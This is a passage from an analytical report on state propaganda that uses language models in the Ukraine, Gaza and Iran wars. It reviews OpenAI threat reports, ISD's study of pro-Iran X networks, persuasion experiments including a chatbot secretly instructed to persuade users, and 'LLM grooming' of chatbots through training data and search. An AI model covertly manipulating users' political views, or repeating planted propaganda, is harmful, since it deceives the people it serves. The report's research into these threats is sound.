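Anthropic published its report on Claude two months after this assessment, and OpenAI published its report on Bogus Bylines three months after it. The reports add stronger evidence about text, but the uses they describe are planning, editing and writing letters to editors. They don't support the idea that language models produced the war's most popular Iranian propaganda.

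### The United States

The Intercept (2025) reviewed a document in which US Special Operations Command listed technology it hoped to buy over the next five to seven years. The list included machine-learning software that would "influence foreign target audiences" and "suppress dissenting arguments". The software was meant for military information support operations, the armed forces' name for messages designed to influence foreign audiences. The Department of Defense Inspector General says the purposes of these operations include deterrence and reducing enemy aggression.

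The command was interested in "agentic" systems, which are supposed to carry out long tasks with little human instruction. The Intercept explains that these can work together with language models like the one behind ChatGPT. The document argued that events online move too fast for military staff to engage an audience adequately, and that a purpose-built program could help "control narratives".

Special Operations Command's wish list is evidence of what the command wants, but it doesn't show that the command signed a contract, received a working system or sent anyone a message. Investigators have not identified a model or a campaign either. The document comes from a named military command, and in that respect it is better evidence than most of what is known about Russia or Iran. For Storm-2035 and Bogus Bylines, investigators have the model's logs but no named government office.

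American agencies buy access to language models for many kinds of office work, on terms that providers may adapt for government customers. A purchase is evidence of influence work only if the contract or another record shows that the agency wanted the model for that purpose.

The White House's videos about the war with Iran are edited footage that the government publishes in its own name, so they are public diplomacy. They are not evidence that anyone used a language model, even if they are misleading or in poor taste.

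### Other wars and who gets watched

This evidence does not show whether India or Pakistan used language models for propaganda during their fighting in May 2025, or whether either side in Sudan's civil war has done so. As with Ukraine and Gaza, a case from those wars would need proof that a language model was used and that a state was involved.

Reports of "AI propaganda" often meet only half of that standard, or none of it. Max Lesser of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies told Tuquero that accounts in India and Pakistan were spreading false claims about the Iran war. Some seemed to be doing it for money from the platforms. Their location is not evidence of what the Indian or Pakistani government did, in that war or their own. Recorded Future mentions a network linked to China that posted AI-generated content criticizing the American strikes on Iran. China was not fighting in that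 war, and "AI-generated content" might mean pictures rather than text.

American providers and researchers also see some countries' campaigns much better than others'. OpenAI and Anthropic learn little about a government that doesn't use their models. Researchers outside the companies depend on what platforms reveal. In the Clemson study, X's data showed that some supposedly British accounts connected through an "Iran Android App", and Instagram's data placed eight accounts in Iran. Researchers at an American university would have far less evidence about a campaign in Urdu or Sudanese Arabic that spread through private messaging groups.

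Research in other languages gives a different picture even of Iran, which these researchers watch closely. Mahsa Alimardani of the human rights organisation Witness co-wrote a study of more than 9.3 million tweets from Iranian influence operations between 2008 and 2020. The operations mainly targeted the Arab world, not the United States, and more than 86 per cent of the Arabic tweets got no response. Alimardani told Tuquero that Iran's information operations most consistently targeted its own population during periods of unrest. The well-known cases, with their invented American journalists and fake Scots, may reflect who was looking as much as where Iran spent its effort.

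The Trump administration reduced the US government's ability to track foreign influence campaigns when it closed the FBI's task force on foreign influence and the State Department's Global Engagement Center, which had studied foreign propaganda. University researchers still follow some of this activity, including campaigns from countries that are not America's enemies. Linvill's team at Clemson also found the first 37 accounts of PRISONBREAK, the probably Israeli network that Fittarelli and colleagues exposed.

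## Whether language models help propaganda reach people

If Ben Nimmo is right that distribution is what limits propaganda's reach, the same kind of text should reach many people or few depending on who posts it. OpenAI's logs from one Russian operation provide something close to a test of this.

### Six tweets from one prompt

OpenAI linked a group of ChatGPT accounts to Rybar, the pro-Russian network, and named their activity Fish Food. The users mostly wrote prompts in Russian and asked for posts in Russian, English or Spanish. Some of these posts appeared under Rybar's name. Others appeared on X and Telegram accounts that declared no connection to Rybar, so OpenAI describes the operation as a content farm, a central supplier of text for many accounts.

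OpenAI traced six tweets from one prompt to six X accounts and compared their audiences. The most popular tweet had over 150,000 views and came from an account with more than 600,000 followers. The least popular had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers.

The six tweets shared the same model, user, prompt and platform, so none of these factors can explain why one tweet had more than 2,600 times as many views as another. But each tweet was worded differently, and the accounts may have posted at different times to followers with different interests. The two tweets are also the most and least viewed of only six.

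Follower counts, OpenAI's preferred explanation, don't fully explain the gap in views. The larger account had about 725 times as many followers as the smaller one, but the difference in views was much greater. The larger account got roughly one view for every four followers, while the smaller one got one for every 14 or 15. Reposts, X's recommendations, automated views or better wording could explain the rest.

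A more serious limitation is that ChatGPT wrote all the tweets, so the comparison can't show whether the large account would have done better or worse with a tweet written by a person. Some of these accounts also seem to have posted material that didn't come from OpenAI's models. Comparing the two kinds of post on a single account would be a better test of whether a model helps, although another company's model may have written some of the other material.

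The operation also used ChatGPT to make its accounts look as if they were responding to each other. Four Telegram channels posted texts from one batch, two of them while quoting posts by the other two. Quoting a post shows it to a second channel's followers, so the generated text played a small part in distribution here. The channels could have achieved much the same by forwarding the posts without comment.

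Rybar seems to have considered distribution worth charging for. According to OpenAI, the main user asked ChatGPT to translate a list of services that Rybar could offer clients, including running X and Telegram accounts, paid publication in French-language media and a network of amplifiers.

### A billion views on X

Two networks of pro-Iranian accounts reached a far larger recorded audience during the first month of the 2026 war. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism and online manipulation, reported their view counts for 28 February to 27 March in *How pro-Iran networks gained a billion views on war propaganda* (2026). It counted more than 772 million views for one network, which it called BRICS4CLICKS, and 370 million for the other, Verified4War.

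The analysts found the first accounts in their own "For You" feeds, where X's algorithm chooses posts for each user. They recorded the accounts' locations, creation dates and name changes, then used monitoring software to see which accounts reposted each other. This led them to more accounts, and they eventually collected data on 23 in the BRICS4CLICKS network and 18 in Verified4War. The BRICS4CLICKS accounts took 82 per cent of their reposts from each other, and the Verified4War accounts took 91 per cent.

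These figures are good evidence of coordination. However, analysts who start from the "For You" feed will mostly find accounts that X is already promoting. The study therefore can't show how many similar networks tried the same methods and failed.

The accounts in BRICS4CLICKS had just under a million followers between them, far too few to explain 772 million views. ISD attributes the reach to X's algorithm and to large accounts that engaged with the posts. Accounts with more than 50,000 followers shared or replied to the network's posts over 2,000 times, and accounts with more than 500,000 did so about 100 times. This fits Nimmo's view that a campaign depends on who passes its material on. It also shows that operators don't always need a large following, because a platform's algorithm can recommend their posts to people who don't follow them.

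Paid verification may have helped the accounts reach more people. All the Verified4War accounts subscribed to X Premium, which comes with a blue check mark, and 82 per cent had obtained the mark in February or March. Nearly two-thirds of the BRICS4CLICKS accounts had bought a subscription since February. ISD argues that the marks helped the accounts look legitimate while they posed as news outlets or military organisations. But ISD didn't compare the accounts with similar ones that hadn't paid, so it is unclear how many views the subscriptions added.

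The study doesn't give the share of posts or views that came from AI-made content, and it doesn't report that a language model wrote any of the posts. Its examples of AI-made content are mainly videos, including one of an Iranian missile attack on Tel Aviv that had more than 11 million views. The most viewed BRICS4CLICKS post named the countries whose ships could pass through the Strait of Hormuz, and Verified4War's most viewed post repeated a rumour that Netanyahu was dead. Anyone could have written either post in a minute without a language model, so the billion views are not evidence that language models increase reach.

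The study also didn't show that a government ran either network. Iranian embassies in South Africa and Australia shared BRICS4CLICKS posts, as did Mikhail Ulyanov, a Russian diplomat in Vienna, but officials can share posts they didn't order. ISD found no other sign of state backing and couldn't tell whether the operators wanted money or believed in the cause.

### What the Breakout ratings measure

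An operation that OpenAI called Trolling Stone had no connection to a war but is useful for comparing ratings. Users in several countries generated articles and comments about Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader arrested in Argentina. The operation's Facebook pages typically had a few hundred followers, and their posts got fewer than ten reactions each. OpenAI still placed the operation at the low end of Category 4 on the Breakout Scale because regional news sites in Argentina appeared to have published some of its articles.

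The table sets it beside the main operations that OpenAI has rated in connection with the wars in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran.

| Operation | Main ways of reaching people | Placement in outside news outlets | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad Grammar | Telegram comments | None reported | 2 or below |
| Doppelganger | Own websites, social media comments | None reported | 2 or below |
| Stoic | Own websites, fake accounts | None reported | 2 |
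| Storm-2035 (accounts banned by February 2025) | Own websites, fake accounts | None reported | Low 2 |
| Stop News | YouTube, X, own websites | Partnerships that were probably fictional | 2, lowered from 3 |
| Bogus Bylines, comments | Replies on social media | None | 2 |
| Burke Institute | Own website, social media, Telegram channels | None reported | Low 3 |
| Fish Food | Established X and Telegram accounts | None found | Top of 3 |
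| Trolling Stone | Facebook pages, news sites | Yes | Low 4 |
| No Bell | News sites, Facebook pages | Yes | Low 4 |
| Bogus Bylines, articles | Articles pitched to online outlets | Yes | 4 |
| Dark Clark | Front institute, forgeries, deceived schools | Yes, and a politician responded | 5 |

All the operations rated 4 or above got material into outside news outlets, and none of the lower-rated ones did so convincingly. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI also found that, among the 30 covert operations it has exposed in two and a half years, those whose content appeared in real media tended to reach further than those that relied on fake social media accounts.

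The table can't confirm that finding, because an operation can be rated Category 4 for a newspaper article that nobody reads. One Fish Food tweet had over 150,000 views, but the operation ranks below Trolling Stone. The scale of one to six is easy to mistake for a measure of severity, and Johnson's article presents it as one.

To test whether newspapers bring a larger audience, researchers would need readership figures for the articles themselves, not just the outlets' follower counts.

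Some placements are also much easier to get than others. One of the invented Bogus Bylines journalists posted in the community section of Daily Kos, a progressive American site. The site told NPR that anyone can register to write there and that staff don't review posts before publication, so publishing there is more like posting on social media than persuading an editor. Middle East Monitor, a British outlet, is a better example of successful placement. It published at least 21 articles by four of the fake authors, according to NBC News, which NPR cites.

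The two pro-Iranian networks would be hard to place on the scale. ISD studied only X, and material that spreads in several communities on one platform belongs in Category 2. But George Galloway, a former British member of Parliament, and the Russian philosopher Alexander Dugin both engaged with Verified4War's posts, and amplification by prominent people could justify Category 5. The billion views wouldn't determine the category, because the scale isn't based on view counts.

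### How measures of reach mislead

X counts a view when a post appears on a user's screen, whether the user reads it or scrolls past, and one person can account for several views. The networks' combined total of about 1.14 billion views therefore doesn't measure how many people they reached. It could mean that 100 million people saw about eleven posts each, or that 10 million people saw more than a hundred each.

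Some of the views may not have come from people. ISD accepts that both networks probably used coordinated accounts to inflate their popularity. At least five Verified4War posts that asked questions such as "do you stand with Iran" drew more than 1,000 replies each, which ISD treats as a possible sign of automation. The recorded view counts can also be uncertain. ISD's article gives the most popular BRICS4CLICKS post more than 16 million views in the main text and over 20 million in a screenshot caption, perhaps because the analysts took the figures at different times.

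Follower counts can also mislead. Arab News reported that Stoic's fake accounts had more than 40,000 followers, while Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* reports that about 2,000 accounts followed the firm's Instagram accounts. Both figures can be right because they cover different platforms, but a writer could make the campaign look large or small by choosing which one to cite.

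Commercial estimates of a campaign's size need particular care because Cyabra and similar companies sell tools for detecting fake accounts, which gives them a business reason to find large campaigns. Their estimates also depend on software that classifies accounts as real or fake, and outsiders usually can't repeat the calculation. If the software wrongly includes a few popular accounts run by real people, the campaign's estimated reach can rise greatly. Cyabra's figures may be right, but an estimate is more useful when the company publishes the list of accounts behind it.

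Operators' internal reports are even less reliable, because the people who write them want to keep their jobs or contracts. Lautman writes that Dark Clark's operators claimed credit for a false story that President Javier Milei of Argentina had bought Cartier collars for his dogs. Investigators had previously linked that story to Politology. Dark Clark may have belonged to Politology, or its operators may have been taking credit for someone else's work.

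Some operators have recorded failures too. The ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement reported that one unit had made over 50,000 posts on more than 200 Western platforms, and that fewer than 150 got over 300 shares or comments. OpenAI couldn't verify everything the user wrote, but this figure is more believable than a boast because the user had little reason to invent such a poor result.

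The instructions for Trolling Stone help explain why people keep producing material that gets so little attention. They set a quota of 20 posts a day for each fake account and called for daily progress updates. OpenAI thought the operation was designed more to create the appearance of engagement than to achieve it. A language model is very useful for meeting such a quota, whether or not anybody reads the posts.

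### The case that cheaper text increases reach

Those who expect language models to increase reach argue that cheaper text lets an operator publish many more posts, so a campaign can succeed even if most of them fail. The Chinese unit's figures imply that at most 0.3 per cent of its posts got more than 300 shares or comments. If every post had a 0.3 per cent chance of doing so, independently of the others, a campaign of 100 posts would have about a 26 per cent chance of at least one success, and a campaign of 1,000 posts would have about a 95 per cent chance.

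This argument's weakness is that it assumes every post has the same chance of success. The Fish Food tweets suggest that the chance depends heavily on the account, so another thousand posts from accounts without followers may add very little. Platforms also remove accounts. In the campaign against Sanae Takaichi, the Chinese user reported losing almost 200 accounts in the first few days. None of the campaign's YouTube videos that OpenAI found had more than four views. Even 300 shares is a modest success, and some may have come from the campaign's own accounts.

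Models may help propaganda reach people more by improving the text than by producing more of it, because better text can give an operator access to someone else's audience. A newspaper editor won't accept an article in broken English, so an operator who can't write well can't reach readers that way. Darren Linvill of Clemson University told NPR that AI had helped the people behind Bogus Bylines produce writing that "looked and felt and read authentic", and that an Iranian operation would have struggled more with this a few years ago.

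Bogus Bylines is the best evidence so far that a language model helped wartime propaganda reach people. It isn't conclusive, since nobody knows how many of the articles the editors would have accepted without ChatGPT's revisions. Antoniuk quotes OpenAI as saying that both this operation and Dark Clark "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age". Operations can also get good text by paying people to write it. According to Lautman, Dark Clark's front institute published more than 60 articles, many of them original research by people it had hired.

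Language models also let a small team address several audiences at once, because they can translate and draft text. OpenAI's *Disrupting a covert Iranian influence operation* shows headlines from two of Storm-2035's websites, one about Kamala Harris's choice of running mate and the other accusing X of censoring Donald Trump. Jessica Brandt, a former director of the US government's Foreign Malign Influence Center, argues in a piece for CFR that the Burke Institute's operators could promote the institute in several languages without the mistakes that used to give such campaigns away.

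Language models could eventually help propaganda reach more people by keeping a fake institution or persona active until it has a reputation. A fake expert who comments every day for two years may eventually be invited to write for a newspaper or speak on a podcast. The Burke Institute's small audience doesn't rule this out, because the institute was only about 18 months old when OpenAI exposed it. No public case yet involves an institution or persona that a model kept going for years until it attracted a large audience.

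The known campaigns may also be weaker than the ones nobody has found, so it is risky to infer from the table that most campaigns using language models reach few people. This matters less when comparing parts of a single operation, such as Bogus Bylines' articles and comments, because OpenAI caught the people behind both. But those comparisons can't show how many people a more careful operator with a large audience would reach.

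## Whether model-written messages change opinions about a war

The best evidence on how often model-written messages change minds comes from experiments in which researchers randomly choose who gets a message and who doesn't. If the two groups' opinions then differ by more than chance would explain, the message caused the difference. Most of these experiments are about domestic politics, but two used articles from real propaganda campaigns.

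### Propaganda articles

For *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (2024), Goldstein, Chao and colleagues surveyed 8,221 American adults in December 2021, almost a year before ChatGPT's release. They took six short articles from covert campaigns, apparently from Iran or Russia, and had GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, write three new articles on each subject. Four of the six subjects were about American drone strikes or Syria. Each respondent read articles on two subjects and said whether they agreed with the main claim. For comparison, respondents gave their opinion on the other four subjects without reading anything.

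Of the people who had read nothing, 24.4 per cent agreed with the claims, compared with 47.4 per cent of those who read the original propaganda and 43.5 per cent of those who read GPT-3's versions. Two of GPT-3's 18 articles failed to make the claim. Excluding them raised GPT-3's figure to 45.6 per cent, and chance could explain the remaining gap. When the researchers improved the model's instructions and counted only the most persuasive article on each subject, the figure was 52.7 per cent, above the original. But they picked those articles after seeing the survey results, so some probably scored well partly by chance.

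These effects are large partly because the claims were easy to accept. One was that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for a wall on the US-Mexico border. Few Americans probably had a view on that, so readers who agreed were accepting a supposed fact, which is much easier than changing sides on a war. The survey also questioned people right after they read the text and did not follow up later. Newer models write far better than GPT-3, so the study is now mainly useful as a minimum, showing that even a primitive model could nearly match what propagandists were writing at the time.

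A Russian campaign that switched to a language model partway through later provided a more realistic test. In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) studied DC Weekly, which posed as an American news site and worked like the later CopyCop sites. It had helped spread a false story, repeated by members of the US Congress, that President Zelensky had bought luxury yachts. Until 20 September 2023, the site mostly copied articles word for word from The Gateway Pundit, a right-wing American site, and RT, a Russian state broadcaster. From then on, it used an OpenAI model to rewrite articles, many of them from Fox News and Russian state media.

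After the switch, DC Weekly published 2.4 times as many articles a day. The site had slowed down in the two months before the switch, so Wack and colleagues used an earlier, busier period for the comparison, which makes the estimate more cautious. The average article also covered a wider range of topics, with its score on a measure of spread across 28 topics rising from 0.29 to 0.45. Some of the change could have had other causes, such as Hamas's attack on Israel less than three weeks after the switch. However, coverage of guns and crime grew even after the researchers allowed for articles that mentioned Israel or Ukraine.

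They then showed 880 American adults articles about the war in Ukraine, drawn at random from ten the site had published before the switch and ten it had published afterward. Both kinds increased agreement with the article's main claim. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance, and readers found the site equally credible whichever period the articles came from.

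This is the most direct evidence on wartime propaganda, because the articles came from a real campaign and dealt with an ongoing war. But the two sets of articles covered different stories, and the older ones were copied from other outlets, so the experiment doesn't isolate the model's effect on the writing. With only 20 articles, it could also have missed a modest loss of quality. It suggests that the operators could publish more than twice as much without making each article noticeably less convincing, but gives no reason to think that the model made readers easier to persuade.

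*LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) describes three experiments with 4,829 people in all. Model-written messages changed some readers' attitudes even on familiar, divisive American questions such as a carbon tax and a ban on assault weapons.

### Conversations

The largest study of persuasion by conversation is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues in *Science* in 2025. In the study, 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues, and rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after. Compared with a group that had no persuasive conversation, a conversation moved opinion towards the model's side by 9.4 points on average. Participants only had to complete two exchanges to be paid, but the average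 conversation lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes.

Some participants read a 200-word message from a model instead of talking to it. Conversation with one OpenAI model was 41 per cent more persuasive than its message, and conversation with another was 52 per cent more persuasive. The gain was about three points in each case. A month later, between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect remained.

*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025), by Argyle, Busby and colleagues, did not find the same advantage. Neither interactive messages nor messages tailored to the reader were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that earlier studies with results unlike theirs were smaller. The two teams largely agree about tailoring, though. In the British study, giving a model personal information about the participant added less than half a point on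 average, and no method added more than one point. This is a reason to doubt that tailoring makes messages much more persuasive for GoLaxy, the Chinese company that claims to write them for individual targets. However, a government might have more revealing information about people than a survey does.

The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. Those that made more checkable claims changed more minds, and telling a model to rely on facts and evidence worked better than telling it to use stories or moral appeals. But the same instruction made some models less accurate. With one version of GPT-4o, the share of accurate claims fell from 78 to 62 per cent. The false claims did not seem to be what persuaded people, since a model told to make things up became less accurate but no more persuasive. A government with enough true but one-sided facts may therefore have little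 need to make up false ones.

Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a program to pick the most persuasive of several possible replies. It improved a small open-weight model from about 6 points to about 9, which matched a version of GPT-4o. This supports Lukasz Olejnik's argument that propagandists can do without commercial providers.

In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, Vargiu and Nai (2025) describe an experiment that Lin and colleagues published in Nature. Before the 2024 election, more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Support for the candidate the model argued for rose by 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, and about a third of the effect remained a month later. In a similar experiment on a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs, the effect was more than 10 points.

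The difference between those two results may be a rough guide to how easily messages change opinions about war. Nearly every American already had a view of Trump, while few had thought much about psychedelics. American opinion on Israel and Gaza is probably closer to the Trump case by now. A claim that Ukraine is secretly recruiting soldiers in Ecuador is closer to the psychedelics case, since most people who hear it have nothing to compare it with.

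Models may also be more persuasive than the people a government could hire. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared them with elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, and the models were more persuasive. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also found sizeable effects on behaviour, not just on survey answers, in experiments that involved petitions, though signing a petition takes little effort.

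None of these conversation studies was designed to measure opinions about a particular war. The British study covered foreign policy and defence, but its main results are averages over hundreds of issues.

### Why effects may shrink outside experiments

Such experiments measure a message's effect on people who are already paying attention to it, while a real campaign has to get that attention first. Researchers sometimes treat the results as evidence that real campaigns work. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) cites several of them to support the statement that AI-generated content is "impactful".

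Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, measured how much covert persuasion by a chatbot changes people's political views. They built a chatbot and paid 3,160 registered voters in three American states to use it for ordinary tasks. After four weeks, they secretly instructed it to argue with some users about universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It took the side opposite the user's and raised the subject only when it fitted the conversation. The other users had a normal chatbot, and some of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

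Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary), while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. The open conversation shifted support for a proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month by 21 percentage points, compared with a one-point shift from the covert effort that could be due to chance.

This was partly because the subject rarely came up. The researchers chose basic income because it is relevant to everyday conversations about work and money, and halfway through they added features that encouraged such conversations. The chatbot still mentioned basic income in only about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of the users it was supposed to persuade never saw a mention. The war in Iran accounted for 0.7 per cent of conversations, although the United States was fighting in it.

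Rarity doesn't explain everything, because even the people who received the arguments changed their opinions by only about 0.068 standard deviations. A passing remark in a conversation about something else seems to persuade people much less than a proper discussion. Users with the altered chatbot were also slightly more likely to say it was trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to recommend it.

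Velez and colleagues studied what a chatbot's owner could do, and a government usually isn't in that position. A government that uses a persona to write to strangers about Gaza can choose the subject and discuss it at length, which should help it persuade them. However, it has to get replies from people who never asked to hear from it and aren't being paid to continue.

Experiments also usually present one side of the argument. Vargiu and Nai point out that in real politics people receive many competing messages and can ignore any of them. This matters more in a war, because the other government is campaigning too and events keep shifting public attention. The one-month follow-ups capture some of this, since participants followed the news as usual during that month, but nobody deliberately sent them the opposing case.

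The evidence on whether strong existing views limit persuasion is mixed. In the British study, people who initially disagreed with the model moved by 15.2 points, more than the average participant. But they had further to move on the scale, and people can disagree with a statement without caring much about it. Velez and colleagues found that the open conversation had, if anything, less effect on people with more extreme views. Ethan Porter, who studies misinformation at George Washington University and took no part in the Nature and Science studies, told Scientific American that they show people don't simply reject evidence that contradicts their beliefs. That seems right, but a few points of movement on a 100-point scale won't change which side most committed supporters favor.

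Effects fade at different speeds. Early in the American study, the researchers had some users discuss social media with a chatbot that favoured it, and 60 per cent of the effect remained after three weeks. A campaign can try to offset fading by repeating its messages. The weekly surveys on basic income showed no sign that an effect built up over the eight weeks, but the dose was so small that this is weak evidence about heavier repetition.

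Persuasion also depends on what people know about the source. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,500 people in Britain. Some saw a disclosure label before talking to a chatbot, and others saw a version that also quoted the chatbot's instructions. Disclosing the chatbot's aim made it less persuasive. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026), DiGiuseppe and Robison had ChatGPT argue against common misconceptions about economics. ChatGPT was less persuasive to people who had been given reason to think it was biased.

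Laboratory studies might understate the danger of covert persuasion. According to Nature Asia (2025), participants in the Nature study knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and their opinions still shifted. A covert persona gives no such warning, so it could be more persuasive with the same arguments, at least until its target becomes suspicious.

### From readers to the public

The change in average opinion is the shift among the people reached multiplied by their share of the public, so even a large effect on readers changes the average little when few people read the message. If a campaign moves its readers by 5 percentage points and reaches 2 per cent of the public, average opinion moves by 5 × 0.02, or 0.1 percentage points, before any of the effect fades. The last column of this table assumes that 40 per cent of the effect remains after a month, which is near the top of the range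 in the British study.

| Shift among people reached | Share of the public reached | Immediate change in the average | Change left after a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 2% | 0.1 point | 0.04 point |
| 10 points | 2% | 0.2 point | 0.08 point |
| 5 points | 20% | 1 point | 0.4 point |
| 10 points | 20% | 2 points | 0.8 point |

These are illustrations, not estimates for any real campaign. They show that a propagandist gains much less by doubling a message's persuasiveness than by reaching ten times as many readers, which is consistent with Ben Nimmo's emphasis on distribution.

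The calculation treats the people reached as typical of the public, and they seldom are. People who click on an article about a war often agree with it already, which would make the real effect smaller. But a campaign can also concentrate on a group that matters to it. If it reached 2 per cent of the public, all of them in a group that makes up a tenth of the public, such as young conservatives, it would reach a fifth of that group. A 5-point shift among those people would move the group's average by one point. Stoic aimed its campaign partly at members of Congress, a group too small for the national average to be a useful measure of the effect.

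The sum also leaves out people who hear the message second-hand. If readers repeat a claim to their friends, the effect could spread well beyond those who saw the original, but friends can also talk a reader out of believing the claim.

### The evidence from text messages

The closest real wartime parallel to these experiments is the "Friends for Peace" texts that SparkFire sent to Americans on Israel's behalf. The only published figure on their effect is the company's claim of a 45 per cent "conversion" rate. The Intercept read this as suggesting that almost half the recipients were persuaded, but marketers use "conversion" for almost anything they want a customer to do, including clicking on a link. Even recipients who praised Israel at the end of a conversation may have felt the same way at the start.

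Figures from American election campaigns, all supplied by companies with a commercial interest in texting, suggest that most people ignore such texts. In NPR's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* (July 2026), Marty Santalucia of Vector Political, which sells AI texting, said that 5 to 10 per cent of people reply and that 10 to 20 per cent of those exchange ten or more texts. But he also said the firm had sent 2.5 million texts that year and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, a rate of about 1 per cent. Both figures could be right if the firm texted many people several times or didn't count every reply as a conversation. Subtext, another texting company, advertises a peak response rate of 4.77 per cent as nearly five times the industry standard, which implies that the standard is also about 1 per cent.

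Suppose SparkFire texted 3 million Americans, 1 per cent of them had a conversation, and 45 per cent of those really changed their minds. That would be 13,500 people, or about 0.005 per cent of American adults. The number of recipients is unknown, and the company may have had a better response rate than its competitors. But both figures would need to be many times higher than assumed here for the texts to affect national opinion.

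Individual recipients' reactions are also discouraging for Israel. Chantel, a Christian sceptical of Israel, told Responsible Statecraft that she found the country's attempts to justify its actions "fascinating and disturbing". The most popular comment on one of the linked videos called the message promoting it a scam text. Beth Surdut, the artist who suspected she was talking to a machine, is Jewish and objected more to the method than to the message. According to Ynetnews, she said she did not want to discuss the subject with an AI, "even if it is a cause I believe in". These reactions show that the texts can annoy people, including possible sympathisers, but not how often they do. People the texts had persuaded would have had little reason to contact a journalist.

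SparkFire or its client could test fairly cheaply whether the texts change opinions. They could pick some of the phone numbers at random, send them nothing, and later have an independent pollster ask everyone on the list the same questions about Israel. Comparing everyone who was sent a text with everyone who wasn't would avoid counting only the people who chose to reply. Clock Tower X's contract already calls for regular analysis of public sentiment, but neither company has published such a comparison.

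### What opinion polls can show

Axios' *Trump alum helps Israel mount AI influence campaign* presents a national poll as a "reality check" on Israel's campaign. It cites a recent Pew Research Center survey in which 60 per cent of Americans had an unfavourable view of Israel, up from 53 per cent a year earlier.

The rise shows that the campaign failed to reverse the trend, but not that it had no effect. Its effect depends on what the figure would have been without it, which nobody knows. If unfavourable views would otherwise have reached 61 per cent, the campaign moved national opinion by one point. That seems unlikely, because by the earlier calculation it would take a 5-point shift among a fifth of the public. The campaign might also have put people off and raised the figure slightly.

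The timing makes the poll even less informative. Israel hired Clock Tower X in September 2025 and the texts began that November, so the campaign ran for only part of the year between the two surveys. Americans were also seeing news of the wars, which could easily outweigh anything a contractor sent them. Governments tend to spend more on their image when it is getting worse, so Israel's spending and its unpopularity would rise together even if the campaign worked a little.

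Polls are also too imprecise to detect effects of the likely size. To detect a change of 0.1 percentage points reliably, a pollster would have to question nearly four million people before the campaign and the same number afterwards. An ordinary national poll questions a few thousand at most.

The same objections apply when a government blames its unpopularity on the other side's propaganda. In May 2026 the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, told 60 Minutes that the loss of American support "correlates almost 100% with the geometric rise of social media", Ynetnews reported. Even a correlation that close would not separate the effect of hostile campaigns from that of real footage of the war, which reached Americans through the same apps.

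## Whether states can change what chatbots say about a war

Clock Tower X's websites have so few visitors that they matter mainly if chatbots use them to answer questions about Israel, Gaza or Iran. Text from a website can reach a chatbot's answer through the model's training or through a live search.

### Training and search

Providers train language models to predict the next word in large collections of text, much of it from the web. Many of these collections draw on Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. If a claim appears often enough in a collection, a model trained on it becomes more likely to repeat the claim in its answers. The user sees no link to a source, because the model isn't consulting one. This route is slow, since a page published today can only affect models trained later, but the effect may last as long as those models stay in use.

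Live search is much faster. The chatbot's software looks for pages when someone asks a question and passes some of them to the model, so a new page can affect answers within days. It stops affecting them once the search engine drops it. Scott Stouffer, whose company Market Brew worked on the Clock Tower X sites, described the aim to Axios. Stouffer said that nobody can persuade an AI system directly, but a publisher can make its facts "eligible to be part of" the conversation.

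People use "LLM grooming" both for getting propaganda into a chatbot's training data and for getting it into the search results the chatbot uses, although evidence for one isn't evidence for the other. A chatbot's link to a propaganda site suggests that a search found the site, but it doesn't show whether the site's content was in the training data.

Data voids, topics on which little has been published, make both routes easier. A chatbot asked why Russia invaded Ukraine can draw on thousands of articles, but for a scandal that a propagandist invented last week, the propagandist's version may be the only source until a fact-checker publishes a rebuttal. In many languages, nobody will publish one.

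A chatbot can also cite a source without endorsing it. In one of FDD's tests, ChatGPT said that more than 50 per cent of Gaza was under some form of Israeli control, but it linked to two articles whose headlines gave 70 and 81 per cent. FDD presents this as a contradiction, though the headline figures counted no-go zones and areas under displacement orders, which may cover more land than the army controls. A reader who looked only at the links would have thought the answer more critical of Israel than it was.

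Links are also an unreliable record of where an answer came from. Columbia Journalism Review's *We Compared Eight AI Search Engines. They're All Bad at Citing News* found that AI search engines made up links and cited copies of articles instead of the originals.

### The Pravda network and the audits

The Pravda network is a collection of websites that pose as independent news outlets and republish stories from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin Telegram channels. The sites publish a great deal but have few human readers, so some researchers suspected that they were aimed at chatbots.

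NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, drew wide attention to the suspicion in March 2025. Its report, *A well-funded Moscow-based global 'news' network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025), found that ten leading AI tools repeated the network's false claims 33 per cent of the time. Researchers at the universities of Manchester and Bern then published their own audit in the Harvard Misinformation Review as a challenge to the idea of grooming. ISD, which studied the pro-Iranian networks on X, counted citations of sources tied to the Russian state. FDD's citation study covered state-aligned media from many countries.

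The British think tank Demos used a different Russian source, the Foundation to Battle Injustice. Nilsson-Julien's *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* describes it as a fake human rights organisation that Yevgeny Prigozhin founded in 2021. The EU and the United States have both sanctioned it.

| Audit | Chatbots or models | Questions | What it counted | Rate |
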